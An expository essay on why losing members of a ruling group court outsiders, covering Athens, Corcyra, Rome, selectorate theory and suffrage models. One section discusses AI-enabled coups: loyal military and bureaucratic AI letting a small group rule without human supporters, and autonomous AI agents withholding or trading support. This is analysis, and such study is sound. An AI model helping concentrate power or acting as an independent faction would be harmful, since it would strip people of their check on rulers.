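# Rival rulers who seek support from excluded people or AI systems

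## What does it mean for a ruler to recreate a constituency?

When members of a small ruling group fall out, the weaker side sometimes looks for allies among people who have had no share in power, and may have to give them one in return. Aristotle listed oligarchs turning to the people as one of the causes of an oligarchy's fall. AI gives this pattern a new form, since a ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were machines would need very few human supporters but could still have rivals.

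Athens around 508 BC is an early and clear case. The city had just got rid of its tyrants, and two aristocrats, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, were competing to run it. Cleisthenes was losing. Herodotus wrote in *Histories* (1920, translated by A. D. Godley) that Cleisthenes then brought the Athenian people, until then "debarred from all rights", into his party, raised the number of tribes from four to ten, and became "stronger by far than the rival faction". The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, describes the bargain more explicitly. In Rackham's translation, in *Übersetzung Kleisthenische Reformen*, Cleisthenes had got the worst of it in the "Comradeships", the aristocratic clubs, and enlisted the people by "offering to hand over the government to the multitude".

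### The terms

A *ruling circle* consists of the people who actually share in supreme decisions, whether or not the constitution gives them that power. In a one-party state, it may be a dozen committee members, while a parliament of hundreds votes but decides nothing. Everyone else is an *outsider*, including any AI system with no share in those decisions. A *constituency* is a group whose support a ruler needs, can lose, and therefore has to reward. Something a ruler needs but doesn't have to reward, such as a power station, is not a constituency.

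Recreating a constituency means becoming dependent again on people, or on other agents, whom the ruler could previously ignore. *Courting* means offering outsiders goods, rights or offices in return for support against a rival, as when a ruler hands out grain to win over a crowd. *Enfranchisement* goes further and gives them a lasting formal share in power, such as a vote. If a ruler gives the crowd an assembly that chooses the magistrates, the next ruler will have to deal with that assembly as well.

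Courting starts inside the ruling circle, when one member wants outsiders' help against a colleague. It is easy to confuse with a revolt from below, which can end in the same reforms, but in a revolt the outsiders move first and the rulers make concessions out of fear. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson based their account of democratisation on that fear, which they called the "revolution constraint". As Gallagher and Hanson (2013) summarised it in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, rulers shift policy towards what the excluded want if the threat from them is strong enough. Real cases often mix courting and revolt, since people who are already protesting are easier to recruit.

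Buying off a rival, or the rival's friends in the ruling circle, does not recreate a constituency either. It changes who gets what among people who already had power, without bringing in anyone new.

A ruler also does not create a constituency by bringing in helpers who gain no say in decisions. According to Herodotus, when Isagoras began to lose, he sought help from Cleomenes, the Spartan king and an old friend. Spartan backing could have won him the contest without giving any excluded Athenians a say. Mercenaries are not a constituency either, as long as they take their pay and leave the decisions to others, but they are close to becoming one if they discover that their employer cannot survive without them.

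The same distinction applies to AI. An *obedient AI* does what its controller orders and cannot withhold or transfer its support, so it adds to a ruler's force without adding anyone the ruler must please. An *autonomous AI agent* acts on its own aims and can give, refuse or withdraw support, so only this kind could be a constituency in its own right.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

The best-known formal account of whom a ruler must please is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *winning coalition* is the set of supporters a leader must keep to stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone who could in principle become part of a winning coalition. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), an early short version,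 gives some examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage and so a very large selectorate, but his winning coalition was the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

Most of those guardsmen took no part in top-level decisions, so a winning coalition can be much larger than the ruling circle. An ordinary Iraqi voter belonged to the selectorate but was still an outsider in practice.

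A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as roads or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as monopolies and licence to steal, which go only to supporters. Small coalitions are cheaper to reward with private goods, and public goods become the cheaper option as the coalition grows. Suppose a ruler has a million dollars to spend. Ten generals would get 100,000 dollars each, far more than any of them would gain from a better road. A million voters would get only a dollar each, so the ruler would do better to build the road.

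A rival can of course offer the generals more. But the rival has trouble making the offer last, as Bueno de Mesquita explained in Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022). A challenger can promise to rob the palace and share out the proceeds today, but cannot credibly promise the defectors a place in the coalition tomorrow. In the version of the model that Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, restated, the leader survives as long as

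$$v(g)+u(z)+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(1-\frac{W}{S}\right)u(z)\;\geq\; v(\hat g)+u(\hat z)$$

Here $v(g)$ and $u(z)$ are the value to one supporter of the public and private goods the leader provides. The terms on the right are the value of the rival's best opening offer. $W$ and $S$ are the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on the next period relative to this one. The long expression on the left is what a supporter can expect to lose by defecting. Defectors have only a $W/S$ chance of a place in the new coalition, so they stand to lose most of the future favours. With 300 insiders drawn from 10,000 people, the chance is 3 per cent.

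That gives leaders a good reason to want a small coalition inside a large selectorate, where supporters are frightened and need little reward. This protects a leader less than it seems to if he purges freely. Zeilberger showed that if insiders feel no safer with the incumbent than with the challenger, the incumbent has to match the challenger's offer in full. Even narrow regimes can be full of quarrels. By the end of the 1970s, factional struggles inside the Derg, the military council that ruled Ethiopia, had claimed nearly all of its chief founders.

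According to this theory, nobody at the top should want to let more people in unless forced to. Bueno de Mesquita argued that a leader who foresees a mass uprising may do better by widening the coalition than by trying to crush the revolt, and he named Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic example. Cleisthenes does not fit that description, because the threat to him came from another aristocrat. He does not fit the basic model either, because in that model the challenger obeys the existing rules of the polity and must win over at least one member of the leader's coalition, so the rivals compete only for the support of people who are already inside. Gallagher and Hanson made a related complaint about the 2003 version, in which people outside the selectorate can respond to higher taxes only by working less. They also doubted the statistical evidence for the theory, since the available measures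 of coalition size are hard to separate from measures of political rights and competition. The theory is still useful here for its vocabulary and its account of loyalty, neither of which depends on that evidence.

### How AI could remove the need for supporters

Selectorate theory assumes that every ruler needs someone's support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, traces much of the responsiveness of states to this need: governments have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, so they have had to keep them reasonably content. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how this dependence could end. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

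People plotting a coup today have to persuade human soldiers to join them, or at least to stand aside, and soldiers can refuse. Military robots that fully replaced soldiers might be built to obey one person or a small group, which would remove the possibility of refusal. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that robots making up a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis. Human coups have worked in much the same way, with a few battalions acting while the rest held back because they believed the matter was settled.

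A head of state also relies on civil servants, who use their own judgement, stall, leak documents or refuse orders they think are illegal. Loyal AI systems in the same posts would do none of this. They would also be cheap, so a government could use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to use, for instance by watching many more people or enforcing minor laws only against its opponents.

A general strike works because it stops the economy. Forethought argued that strikes and civil disobedience lose most of their force if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson cited a military government in Ghana that gave way to more democratic rule because so much of society refused to cooperate with it. He thought such a government might be able to ignore that refusal if it had automated replacements. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens than those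 that rely on taxes, and a state that drew its income from AI companies might become less accountable in the same way.

A leader who took power with human help could afterwards replace those helpers, leaving the closest allies until last. The winning coalition, meaning the people the ruler must keep happy, could then be close to empty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) links this to selectorate theory. It cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the claim that even dictators rely on a coalition whose members can desert them, and adds that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders manage with a much smaller one.

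This argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can also do physical work, which is what Davidson and his co-authors had in mind. They did not expect such systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But they worried that leaders have the authority, motives and, in a crisis, excuses to push for loyalty to themselves. It is also uncertain whether AI would end a ruler's dependence or shift it, for example from the army to the company that updates the army's software. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control of AI-run state functions, describes AI as raising the state's capacity while making the ruler dependent on AI agents and the firms that provide them.

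### The argument to be tested

Suppose machines largely replace the people rulers depend on, so that a few people control the machines and nobody else matters to them. Whether this group keeps excluding everyone else depends partly on whether its members stay friends. The argument that it would admit others again has five premises.

1. A few rulers remain, and they quarrel. One person in sole control has no colleague to beat, so the argument does not apply to a finished personal dictatorship.
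2. The weaker ruler can gain by adding outside strength. Outsiders have to improve that ruler's chances by enough to be worth what they cost.
3. Some outsiders have strength to add. They might be ordinary people, if these still had something to offer once AI did the work and the fighting, or they might be autonomous AI agents.
4. The other rulers cannot prevent the appeal. They have every reason to try, for example through an *exclusion pact*, an explicit or tacit agreement that none of them will seek support outside the circle.
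5. The outsiders keep a share afterwards. A winner who can disarm or dismiss them the next morning has used them and owes them nothing.

If all five hold, the ruling circle reopens, though not necessarily very far or to the public at large. The newcomers could be a corps of officers, the people of one province, or a population of AI systems whose interests nobody else shares.

The conclusion also depends on all the premises being true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about one in six.

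Measures against AI-enabled coups could make the first premise more likely to be true. Forethought recommended that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and proposed splitting command among several officials. This is a safeguard in a healthy democracy, but in a country where the other checks had already failed, it could leave several people who each controlled part of the military AI and could not safely ignore the others.

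The AI version of this argument has had little study. Davidson and his co-authors focused mainly on how a small group could seize power and how to stop it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on research into coups, including work on why rulers both need and fear their armies, but its subject is control over digital systems. Most of the evidence is therefore historical, from cities, kingdoms and party states where outsiders could fight, pay taxes or stop work. This makes it a better guide to how losing rulers behave than to whether outsiders in an automated state would still have any power to offer them.

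## Why would a losing member of a ruling group turn to outsiders?

Someone losing a contest inside a ruling group has more reason than the other members to change who takes part. Aristotle wrote in *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that personal rivalry leads oligarchs "to play the demagogue", meaning that they build a following by flattery and promises.

### Aristotle on quarrelling oligarchs

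An oligarch could seek supporters among his fellow oligarchs or outside the ruling group. In Athens, Charicles and his friends gained the upper hand by flattering the Thirty, the junta that ruled the city in 404 BC. Phrynichus and his friends had done the same with the Four Hundred, who seized power in 411. Neither case brought a new group to power. At Larissa, in Thessaly, by contrast, the officials known as guardians of the citizens courted the people because the people elected them. Aristotle expected the same in any oligarchy where only rich men could be magistrates but the heavy infantry or the people chose them, as at Abydos. At Heraclea on the Black Sea, men from outside the government sat in the law courts, and oligarchs flattered them to win their cases.

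The outsiders in these cities could already vote or serve on juries. This must have made them easier to court, because a rival did not have to arm anyone or rewrite the constitution first.

Aristotle also thought it dangerous to narrow an oligarchy, because the members who want equal rights "are compelled to call in the people". Someone who is about to lose a place in the ruling circle has little reason to keep it closed. Long-standing exclusions could cause trouble too. At Cnidos, a father and son could not hold office together, and only the eldest of several brothers could hold it. The notables quarrelled, and the people took advantage by choosing one of the notables as leader and defeating the rest. That was partly a revolt, since the people seem to have taken the initiative. At Massalia (now Marseille) and Istros, rich men without a share in office agitated until the oligarchs let in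 elder brothers and then younger ones. Massalia ended up with a somewhat broader government and Istros with a democracy.

*Aristotle on Faction* sorts quarrels within ruling groups by motive. An oligarch who courts the people to beat a rival already has power and is greedy for more. A rich man thinks the constitution is unfair to him when it bars him from office because his father holds one. Aristotle also describes private feuds over a love affair, a broken engagement, an inheritance and marriages to heiresses, and several of these feuds drew in the whole city. Fairer rules for sharing offices might satisfy the excluded rich man, but they would not curb ambition or settle private feuds. A ruling group can therefore split even when its members agree about policy.

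War gave oligarchs another reason to turn to outsiders. If they did not trust the people to fight for them, they had to hire mercenaries, and the mercenaries' general often made himself tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth. According to Aristotle, some oligarchs anticipated this and gave the people a share in government because they needed them to fight. In peacetime, two factions that distrusted each other might hand the city's defence to an army and a neutral arbiter, who often became master of both.

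Oligarchs who got on well were much safer. At Pharsalus a few men governed a large city, and Aristotle credited this to their good relations with one another. Pharsalus is his only example of a united oligarchy in the chapter, alongside more than a dozen troubled ones, and he describes most cases in a sentence or less. They show that losing oligarchs sometimes turned to the people for support, but Aristotle did not count how many accepted losing instead.

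### Making the fight bigger

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave a more general reason why losers look for allies. He imagined a conflict between Tom and Dick. If Harry joins in, he changes the conflict no matter what he does, because any change in the number of participants changes the balance of forces. A contestant who is ahead would rather keep the fight small, since its outcome is then fairly predictable. The losers in a private conflict appeal to public authority once their position becomes intolerable.

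Schattschneider developed the idea in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), where he compared politics to a fight that attracts a crowd. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, he thought the newcomers were very unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. He also warned that those who started the fight might dislike the result. The Democratic Party grew enormously after 1932, and its old local organisations then came into conflict with the new members.

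This suggests that a losing ruler can have a motive to turn to outsiders even if they are not friendly. A ruler facing certain defeat can gain from almost any disturbance, even an unpredictable one, while the winning ruler has something to lose from it.

Some modern evidence comes from lobbying in Washington. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) drew on more than 300 interviews about 98 randomly chosen policy issues, on which it identified 214 sides. It reported that defenders of existing policy tried to contain a conflict and keep attention low, while challengers tried to expand it. Of the challengers, 85 per cent contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff, compared with 73 per cent of the defenders, and challengers were about twice as likely to draft legislation. But members of Congress are hardly outsiders,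 so these figures are better evidence that challengers work harder than that they bring in excluded people. Lobbyists also run much smaller risks than a member of a junta who appeals to the public.

### Partisan competition

The most developed theories of why rulers share power with outsiders concern voting rights in the nineteenth century. Small, mostly rich electorates agreed to extend the vote to poorer men, even though these men could be expected to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Economists have offered three main explanations, and the one closest to Aristotle's starts with a conflict within the elite.

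*Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) divides the elite into landowners and capitalists, each with its own party. The parties disagree about how much to tax people to promote industry, for example by building railways. Landowners want no such spending, because it raises wages and draws workers off the land. Capitalists want some, and industrial workers want more than the typical capitalist does. Farm workers always want less than industrial workers, and possibly none. The party in office decides how much a worker must earn to vote. The election then produces the policy that the median voter wants, meaning the middle voter when all are ranked by how much spending they favour.

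A hypothetical country of 100 people has 4 landowners, 6 capitalists, 30 industrial workers and 60 farm workers who want hardly any spending. If only the elite votes, the median voter is one of the richer capitalists, who want less spending than the typical capitalist because they pay more of the tax. A liberal government can make the typical capitalist the median voter by enfranchising 4 industrial workers, just enough to cancel out the landowners. It will stop there because more industrial votes would push spending above the level its supporters want. A conservative government does better by enfranchising everyone, because landowners and farm workers make up 64 of the 100 voters.

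In this theory, liberals extend the vote a little, and conservatives extend it either to everyone or to no workers. They choose everyone only if farm workers outnumber industrial workers and want less spending than the elite's median voter. Llavador and Oxoby used this to explain why conservatives backed wide suffrage in Germany in 1871 and Chile in 1874, while French conservatives in 1850 cut the electorate by 62 per cent. They also mentioned J. C. Christensen, a Danish Liberal prime minister who froze electoral changes when he suspected his party would not benefit.

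The workers don't have to threaten anyone for this to happen, but the party that wants their help must control the voting rules, which a losing ruler often doesn't. In the model, the party in office sets those rules alone and can still lose the next election. A minority faction in a junta would first have to find a way to bring outsiders in against the wishes of the people in charge.

### From patronage to public goods

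*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) proposes that members of an elite may want more voters because politicians with a small electorate can buy a majority with personal favours, leaving the rest of the elite with nothing. In a larger electorate, the same money buys a smaller share of the votes, so promising something useful to everyone becomes a better strategy, as in selectorate theory.

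A society of 300 citizens, 150 of whom can vote, illustrates the basic example in their paper. Each citizen has one unit of money. A government can tax it all and either give it to whomever it likes or build a public good, such as a sewer system, worth 3 units to every citizen. One party promises the sewers. With 300 units to spend, its opponent can offer just over 3 units each to almost 100 voters, who then prefer the cash. These voters make up almost two thirds of the electorate, so the opponent wins, and the other 50 or so voters lose their money and get no sewers.

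If all 300 citizens can vote, a party that offers the same favours reaches only a third of them and loses the election, so both parties promise sewers instead. The 100 elite voters who would have received favours are about as well off as before, and the other 50 gain 3 units each. If nobody in the elite knows in advance who will receive the favours, all 150 have a reason to support reform.

In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, members of the elite disagree about extending the vote. The swing voters among them receive the favours and lose from reform. The change passes if the public good is valuable enough and enough other members of the elite prefer it. Lizzeri and Persico proved that if there is no useful public good to provide, every member of the elite opposes an extension, because new voters would only take a share of the existing money.

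Lizzeri and Persico's case was Britain, where cities grew so fast that life expectancy in the large provincial ones was only 29 years in the 1830s. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell over the same century. This is more consistent with an elite that wanted sewers than with one that was buying off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico concluded that their explanation could work without popular pressure, not that such pressure was irrelevant.

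The people who gain most from this reform have been losing in the competition for favours, so they somewhat resemble Aristotle's rivals. But the elite extends the vote by majority decision, and the new voters do not help one faction beat another, because the model assumes that they favour neither party.

### Fear of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the rich gave the poor the vote because promises alone could not remove the threat of revolution. They rejected the idea that quarrels within the elite were the main cause.

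In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt only in some periods. When the poor can revolt, the elite may offer them money or the vote. Money is cheaper, but the poor know the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. If they have the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves in every later period, even when they cannot revolt.

The value of each offer can be worked out from the model. Let $t$ be the most that the poor can gain from taxing the rich in one year, $q$ the chance that revolution is possible in any given year, and $\delta$, as before, the weight people put on the future. The gains from the vote are worth $t/(1-\delta)$. A promise that the elite keeps only when it is afraid is worth

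$$t+\frac{\delta q}{1-\delta}\,t,$$

which is this year's payment plus payments in those later years when the threat returns. With $\delta=0.9$, the vote is worth ten years' payments. If the threat appears one year in ten, the promise is worth only 1.9. If it appears nine years in ten, the promise is worth 9.1. Suppose a revolution would be worth five years' payments to the poor. Rulers who face the rare threat must then concede the vote, while rulers who face the frequent one can keep the peace with money.

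A stronger workers' movement can make enfranchisement less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany's rulers created a welfare state without handing over power, while Britain and France extended the vote, even though Germany had the most developed socialist party in Europe. For Britain, they also quoted the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

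Acemoglu and Robinson thought the British evidence was against the partisan explanation, in which a party extends the vote to win the new voters' support. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one in 1867. This looks like an attempt to win the new voters' gratitude, but the reform increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that both parties thought reform had become unavoidable and were fighting over its terms.

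As they acknowledged, a bad result does not prove that Disraeli wasn't courting voters. The figures for boroughs and counties are better evidence, because he could have foreseen that problem. Llavador and Oxoby replied that the objection applies to theories in which politicians expect votes out of gratitude, while their theory depends on shared economic interests. Popular unrest and party rivalry could both have mattered in 1867. The Hyde Park riots of 1866 could have made some reform hard to avoid, and party rivalry could have affected who carried it and how far it went. Later reforms fit the redistribution explanation better than the early ones. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of British national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the tax system became much more progressive.

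### If outsiders cannot revolt

Rulers would no longer fear revolution if their police or soldiers could suppress any uprising and would never refuse to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, $q$ would then be zero, and the elite would offer the poor neither money nor votes. Acemoglu and Robinson thought that changing social values had mattered more than unrest in giving British women the vote, so rulers might still extend the vote because they believed it was right. But that motive gives them no advantage over a rival.

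The other two explanations can work without a threat of revolt, but both require votes to count. In the model of partisan competition, farm workers are useful to landowners because capitalists accept election results. If capitalists could ignore those results, 60 farm workers with ballots would not strengthen the landowners. Similarly, patronage gives way to public goods only if politicians need a majority to stay in office. A committee that settles its disputes by arresting people has no reason to care how many voters a bribe can reach. For the patronage explanation to apply, the committee must also want some public good that it cannot get more easily in another way.

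Outsiders could also have economic value. In *Why do elites extend property rights*, Langtry (2024) described an elite that has no internal quarrel and no fear of revolution, but still protects more people's property because it wants them to invest. Outsiders won't invest if they expect the elite to take the proceeds. If an elite of $E$ people steals a unit of wealth and divides it equally, each member gets $1/E$. If they spend it on a public good, each gets an amount $G$. They prefer the public good once $E$ is at least $1/G$. If $G$ is one hundredth, an elite of 80 might admit 20 more people, but no more than that, because 100 members are enough to make theft unattractive to the elite and so persuade everyone else to invest.

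Langtry pointed to China's economic reforms after 1978, which gave more people secure property without giving them a vote. Outsiders in this model don't need weapons or votes, but their work must be productive enough for the elite to want more of it. Rulers whose AI systems did all the useful work would not have this motive.

A losing ruler can have reason to court people who are unable to revolt, as long as they can contribute something the rival cannot ignore, such as labour, money, fighting power or votes that both rulers respect. An army too small to defeat a united ruling group may still decide the outcome if the group splits.

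### A worked example

The value of outsiders to a ruler depends on how much strength they can add. In an example with invented numbers, two rulers, A and B, have strengths of 60 and 40. In peace they divide a prize, such as the state's revenue, in proportion to their strengths. If they fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, and the winner takes the whole prize. A group of outsiders can add strength $k$ to whichever side they join. In return, that side promises them a share of the prize if it wins.

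Suppose $k$ is 50 and only B recruits. B's side now has 90 out of 150, so B's chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.60. B does better than in peace if the outsiders receive less than a third of the prize, because a 0.60 chance of two thirds of the prize is worth 40 per cent of it, the same as peace. If only A recruits, A's chance rises from 0.60 to about 0.73, and A gains only if the outsiders accept less than about 18 per cent of the prize.

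Before paying anyone, a ruler who recruits alone gains

$$\frac{k(T-\text{own})}{T(T+k)},$$

where $T$ is the rulers' combined strength, here 100, and "own" is the recruiting ruler's strength. The gain is larger for the ruler with less strength. For B it is 20 percentage points and for A about 13. B is more tempted because there is more of the prize that B doesn't already have.

But A can make an offer too. Each ruler then compares its chance of winning with the outsiders as allies to its chance with them as enemies. These chances are 0.60 and 0.27 for B, and 0.73 and 0.40 for A. The difference is one third for each ruler, so each will promise the outsiders a share with an expected value of up to a third of the prize. B can therefore promise at most about 56 per cent of the prize if it wins, and A at most about 45 per cent. These two promises are worth the same to the outsiders because A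 is more likely to win.

If both rulers bid to this limit, A can expect 40 per cent of the prize, B 27 per cent and the outsiders 33 per cent, whichever side the outsiders choose. Both rulers are worse off than in peace, and together they lose a third of the prize, so they have a good reason to make an exclusion pact.

The table gives the same calculations for a very weak group of outsiders and a very strong one. Its second and third columns show the most a ruler who recruits alone can offer without ending up worse off than in peace.

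| Added strength $k$ | A's limit, recruiting alone | B's limit, recruiting alone | A's expected share if both bid | B's expected share if both bid | Outsiders' expected share if both bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 18% | 33% | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 500 | 36% | 56% | 10% | 7% | 83% |

Outsiders who add almost no strength to a ruler's side receive almost none of the prize, even when two rulers compete for them. Outsiders with five times the rulers' combined strength receive most of it, but they would have the same chance of winning it by fighting for themselves, if they could organise.

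B gains by recruiting outsiders alone but loses if A matches the offer, so a far-sighted B would not recruit them if the peace with A was likely to last. B might still do so if A was slow to respond, if the outsiders would never trust A, or if B expected to lose the 40 per cent anyway. If A is planning a purge that will leave B with nothing, even the 27 per cent from a bidding war is better. This is probably why Aristotle's oligarchs called in the people when someone tried to narrow the oligarchy.

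### What the example leaves out

These calculations assume that fighting destroys none of the prize. If it destroys a fifth and B recruits alone with $k=50$, B gains from fighting only if it offers the outsiders less than a sixth of what remains. A would do better to keep the peace even if the outsiders joined it without a share, because a 0.73 chance of four fifths of the prize is worth slightly less than the 60 per cent A already has. Moderate destruction can therefore deter the stronger ruler from starting a fight without deterring the weaker one.

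The outsiders in the example also believe what the rulers tell them. Outsiders who expect the winner to break the promise will value the offer less or ask for something immediately, such as weapons or an office.

The value of outsiders' help also depends on how strength determines who wins. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, even a little help has some value. If the stronger side always won, outsiders with a strength of 10 would be worthless to B, because 50 still loses to 60. Outsiders with a strength of 21 would decide the outcome, and two rulers who each expected to get nothing without them would offer up to the whole prize for their support. Real conflicts are probably somewhere in between, so a group's value may jump when it becomes just large enough to change the result.

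Finally, the example treats the outsiders as a single group that can choose a side and join it. A million people who each wait for someone else to take the risk may add less strength than a thousand soldiers under one commander. If only a tenth of the outsiders' potential strength of 50 appears, $k$ is 5, and their expected share when both rulers bid falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. A losing ruler may therefore prefer outsiders who already have leaders and some organisation, although they are also the most able to turn against the ruler later.

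## How did Greek and Roman aristocrats use the people against their rivals?

Cleisthenes beat Isagoras with the help of people who had no commander or organisation. Between 133 and 49 BC, a series of Roman politicians also sought support from outsiders against their rivals, usually through a vote, and most of these politicians died violently.

### Athens in 508/7 BC

Isagoras had been elected archon, the chief magistrate, and wanted to reduce the number of citizens. Cleisthenes had been archon under the tyrants and had shown no earlier sympathy for democracy. In *"I Besieged That Man"* (2007), Josiah Ober judged Cleisthenes' appeal to the people improvised and rather desperate. Ober supposed that Cleisthenes proposed changes in the assembly that would secure poorer men's standing as citizens and give them a larger part in politics. If Ober is right, some of Cleisthenes' new supporters risked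 losing their citizenship if he lost.

The common people of Athens may not have been complete outsiders. Godley's translation of Herodotus describes them as "debarred from all rights", but Ober preferred "utterly despised", which doesn't imply that they had no rights. In *Revolutions and a New Order*, another chapter of the same book, Robert Wallace argued that Solon's reforms of 594 BC had let ordinary Athenians elect the city's officials and had given them the decisive voice in the assembly and the people's court. Ober doubted that anyone outside the aristocracy could speak in the assembly. But Cleisthenes could speak there, and poorer men could probably at least attend.

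Isagoras's Spartan friend Cleomenes demanded the expulsion of Cleisthenes, saying his family was under a curse. Cleisthenes slipped out of the city. Cleomenes then arrived with a small force, expelled 700 households that Isagoras had named, and tried to replace the Council with 300 of Isagoras's friends. The councillors refused to go. A crowd of Athenians besieged the Spartans and Isagoras's party on the Acropolis, the city's fortified hill. On the third day the Spartans left under a truce. The Athenians executed others from the garrison and called Cleisthenes and the exiles home.

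Ober concluded that the people had acted on their own, a view he had earlier defended in *The Athenian Revolution* (1996). Cleisthenes and his main supporters were away, and neither Herodotus nor the *Constitution of the Athenians* mentions a commander. In Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, a chorus of old men boasts of having carried out the siege together. Ober compared the uprising to the storming of the Bastille in 1789. He admitted that leaderless revolts are extremely rare, and there may have been leaders whom later Athenians forgot. The Council had also resisted first, which gave the crowd an official body to rally around.

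In Athens, Cleisthenes courted the people, and the people also revolted. They had just driven out a Spartan king without him, so it would have been dangerous for him to break his promise to them.

According to Rackham's translation of the *Constitution of the Athenians*, Cleisthenes kept his promise to the people. Each of the ten new tribes combined districts from the suburbs, the coast and the interior, and each sent fifty members to a Council that grew from 400 to 500. Men were now officially identified by their deme, or local community, so that their fathers' names would not reveal who was newly enfranchised. The members of a deme also voted on whether to accept a man's son as a citizen. Ober pointed out that this made both rich aristocrats and landless labourers dependent on their neighbours' votes.

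Aristocrats continued to lead Athens, but they now had to compete for popular support. Cleisthenes also introduced ostracism, a vote by which the people could send a man into exile. According to the *Constitution*, he did so mainly to get rid of Hipparchus, a relative of the former tyrants. Almost half a century after the siege, Ephialtes used his position as leader of the people to attack the Areopagus, the council of former archons. He prosecuted many of its members and transferred powers from it to the Council of 500, the people and the juries. Cleisthenes had enfranchised the people to defeat a rival, which allowed later politicians to seek their support against rivals of their own.

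### Competing offers at Corcyra

At Corcyra, now Corfu, two factions competed for the support of the same outsiders. Thucydides, in *The Civil War at Corcyra*, traced the fighting of 427 BC to a quarrel among leading citizens over the city's alliance with Athens. Opponents of the alliance prosecuted Peithias, the leader of the commons, and lost. He then won a case against their five richest men for cutting stakes on sacred land, and insisted that they pay a ruinous fine. The faction burst into the council with daggers and killed Peithias and sixty others.

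The oligarchs attacked the commons and won the first battle. The next day, both sides sent messengers into the countryside to offer the slaves freedom. Most of the slaves joined the commons, and the oligarchs brought in 800 mercenaries from the mainland. Fighting resumed after a day's pause, and the commons won because of their numbers and better position.

Both sides had made the slaves the same offer, so the slaves must have had another reason to prefer the commons. Perhaps they doubted that rich slave-owners would keep their word. Thucydides did not explain their choice or mention whether they gained any say in the city.

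The retreating oligarchs burned the houses around the marketplace and much of the merchants' stock, destroying part of what the two factions were fighting over. An Athenian general arranged a settlement, but it did not hold, and when a larger Athenian fleet arrived the commons spent seven days killing their opponents. Thucydides thought that the war between Athens and Sparta encouraged such conflicts, because either faction in a city could call in a foreign ally. A losing faction could seek foreign help, as Isagoras had, instead of sharing power at home.

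### How a Roman politician could reach the people

The Roman Senate was a council of about 300 men, nearly all of them current or former magistrates. Its leading members formed the ruling circle and supervised finance and foreign policy. But only assemblies of citizens could pass laws and elect magistrates. These assemblies voted in blocks, and the side with the most blocks won. Each year the plebeians, all the citizens outside a few old families called patricians, elected ten tribunes, who could propose laws and veto the acts of other magistrates. The urban plebs were the ordinary citizens who lived in the city.

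These citizens could vote on a law but could not propose one. In *'Cultural Hegemony' and the Roman Elite* (2013), Robert Morstein-Marx noted that magistrates let almost no one except senators speak at public meetings. Everyone else could cheer, shout or stay away. A senator who was losing in the Senate could therefore lawfully appeal to people outside it, who could do little in the assemblies until a senator sought their support.

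### The Gracchi and the Senate's counter-offer

Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune from one of Rome's leading families, proposed in 133 BC to divide public land among poor citizens. When his fellow tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill, Tiberius persuaded the assembly to remove Octavius from office. Senators and their followers later beat Tiberius to death.

His brother Gaius became tribune ten years later, although every man of note opposed him, according to Plutarch's *Life of Caius Gracchus, 1–19*. Gaius courted several groups at once, offering land and cheap grain to poor citizens, free clothing to soldiers, and road-building contracts to businessmen. He also put knights, who were rich men outside the Senate, on the juries that tried senators. Plutarch wrote that he added 300 knights to the 300 senators who already served, while Appian, in *Civil Wars*, wrote that he transferred the courts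 to the knights altogether. Plutarch also wrote that Gaius faced the crowd when he spoke in the Forum, whereas earlier popular speakers had faced the Senate's side.

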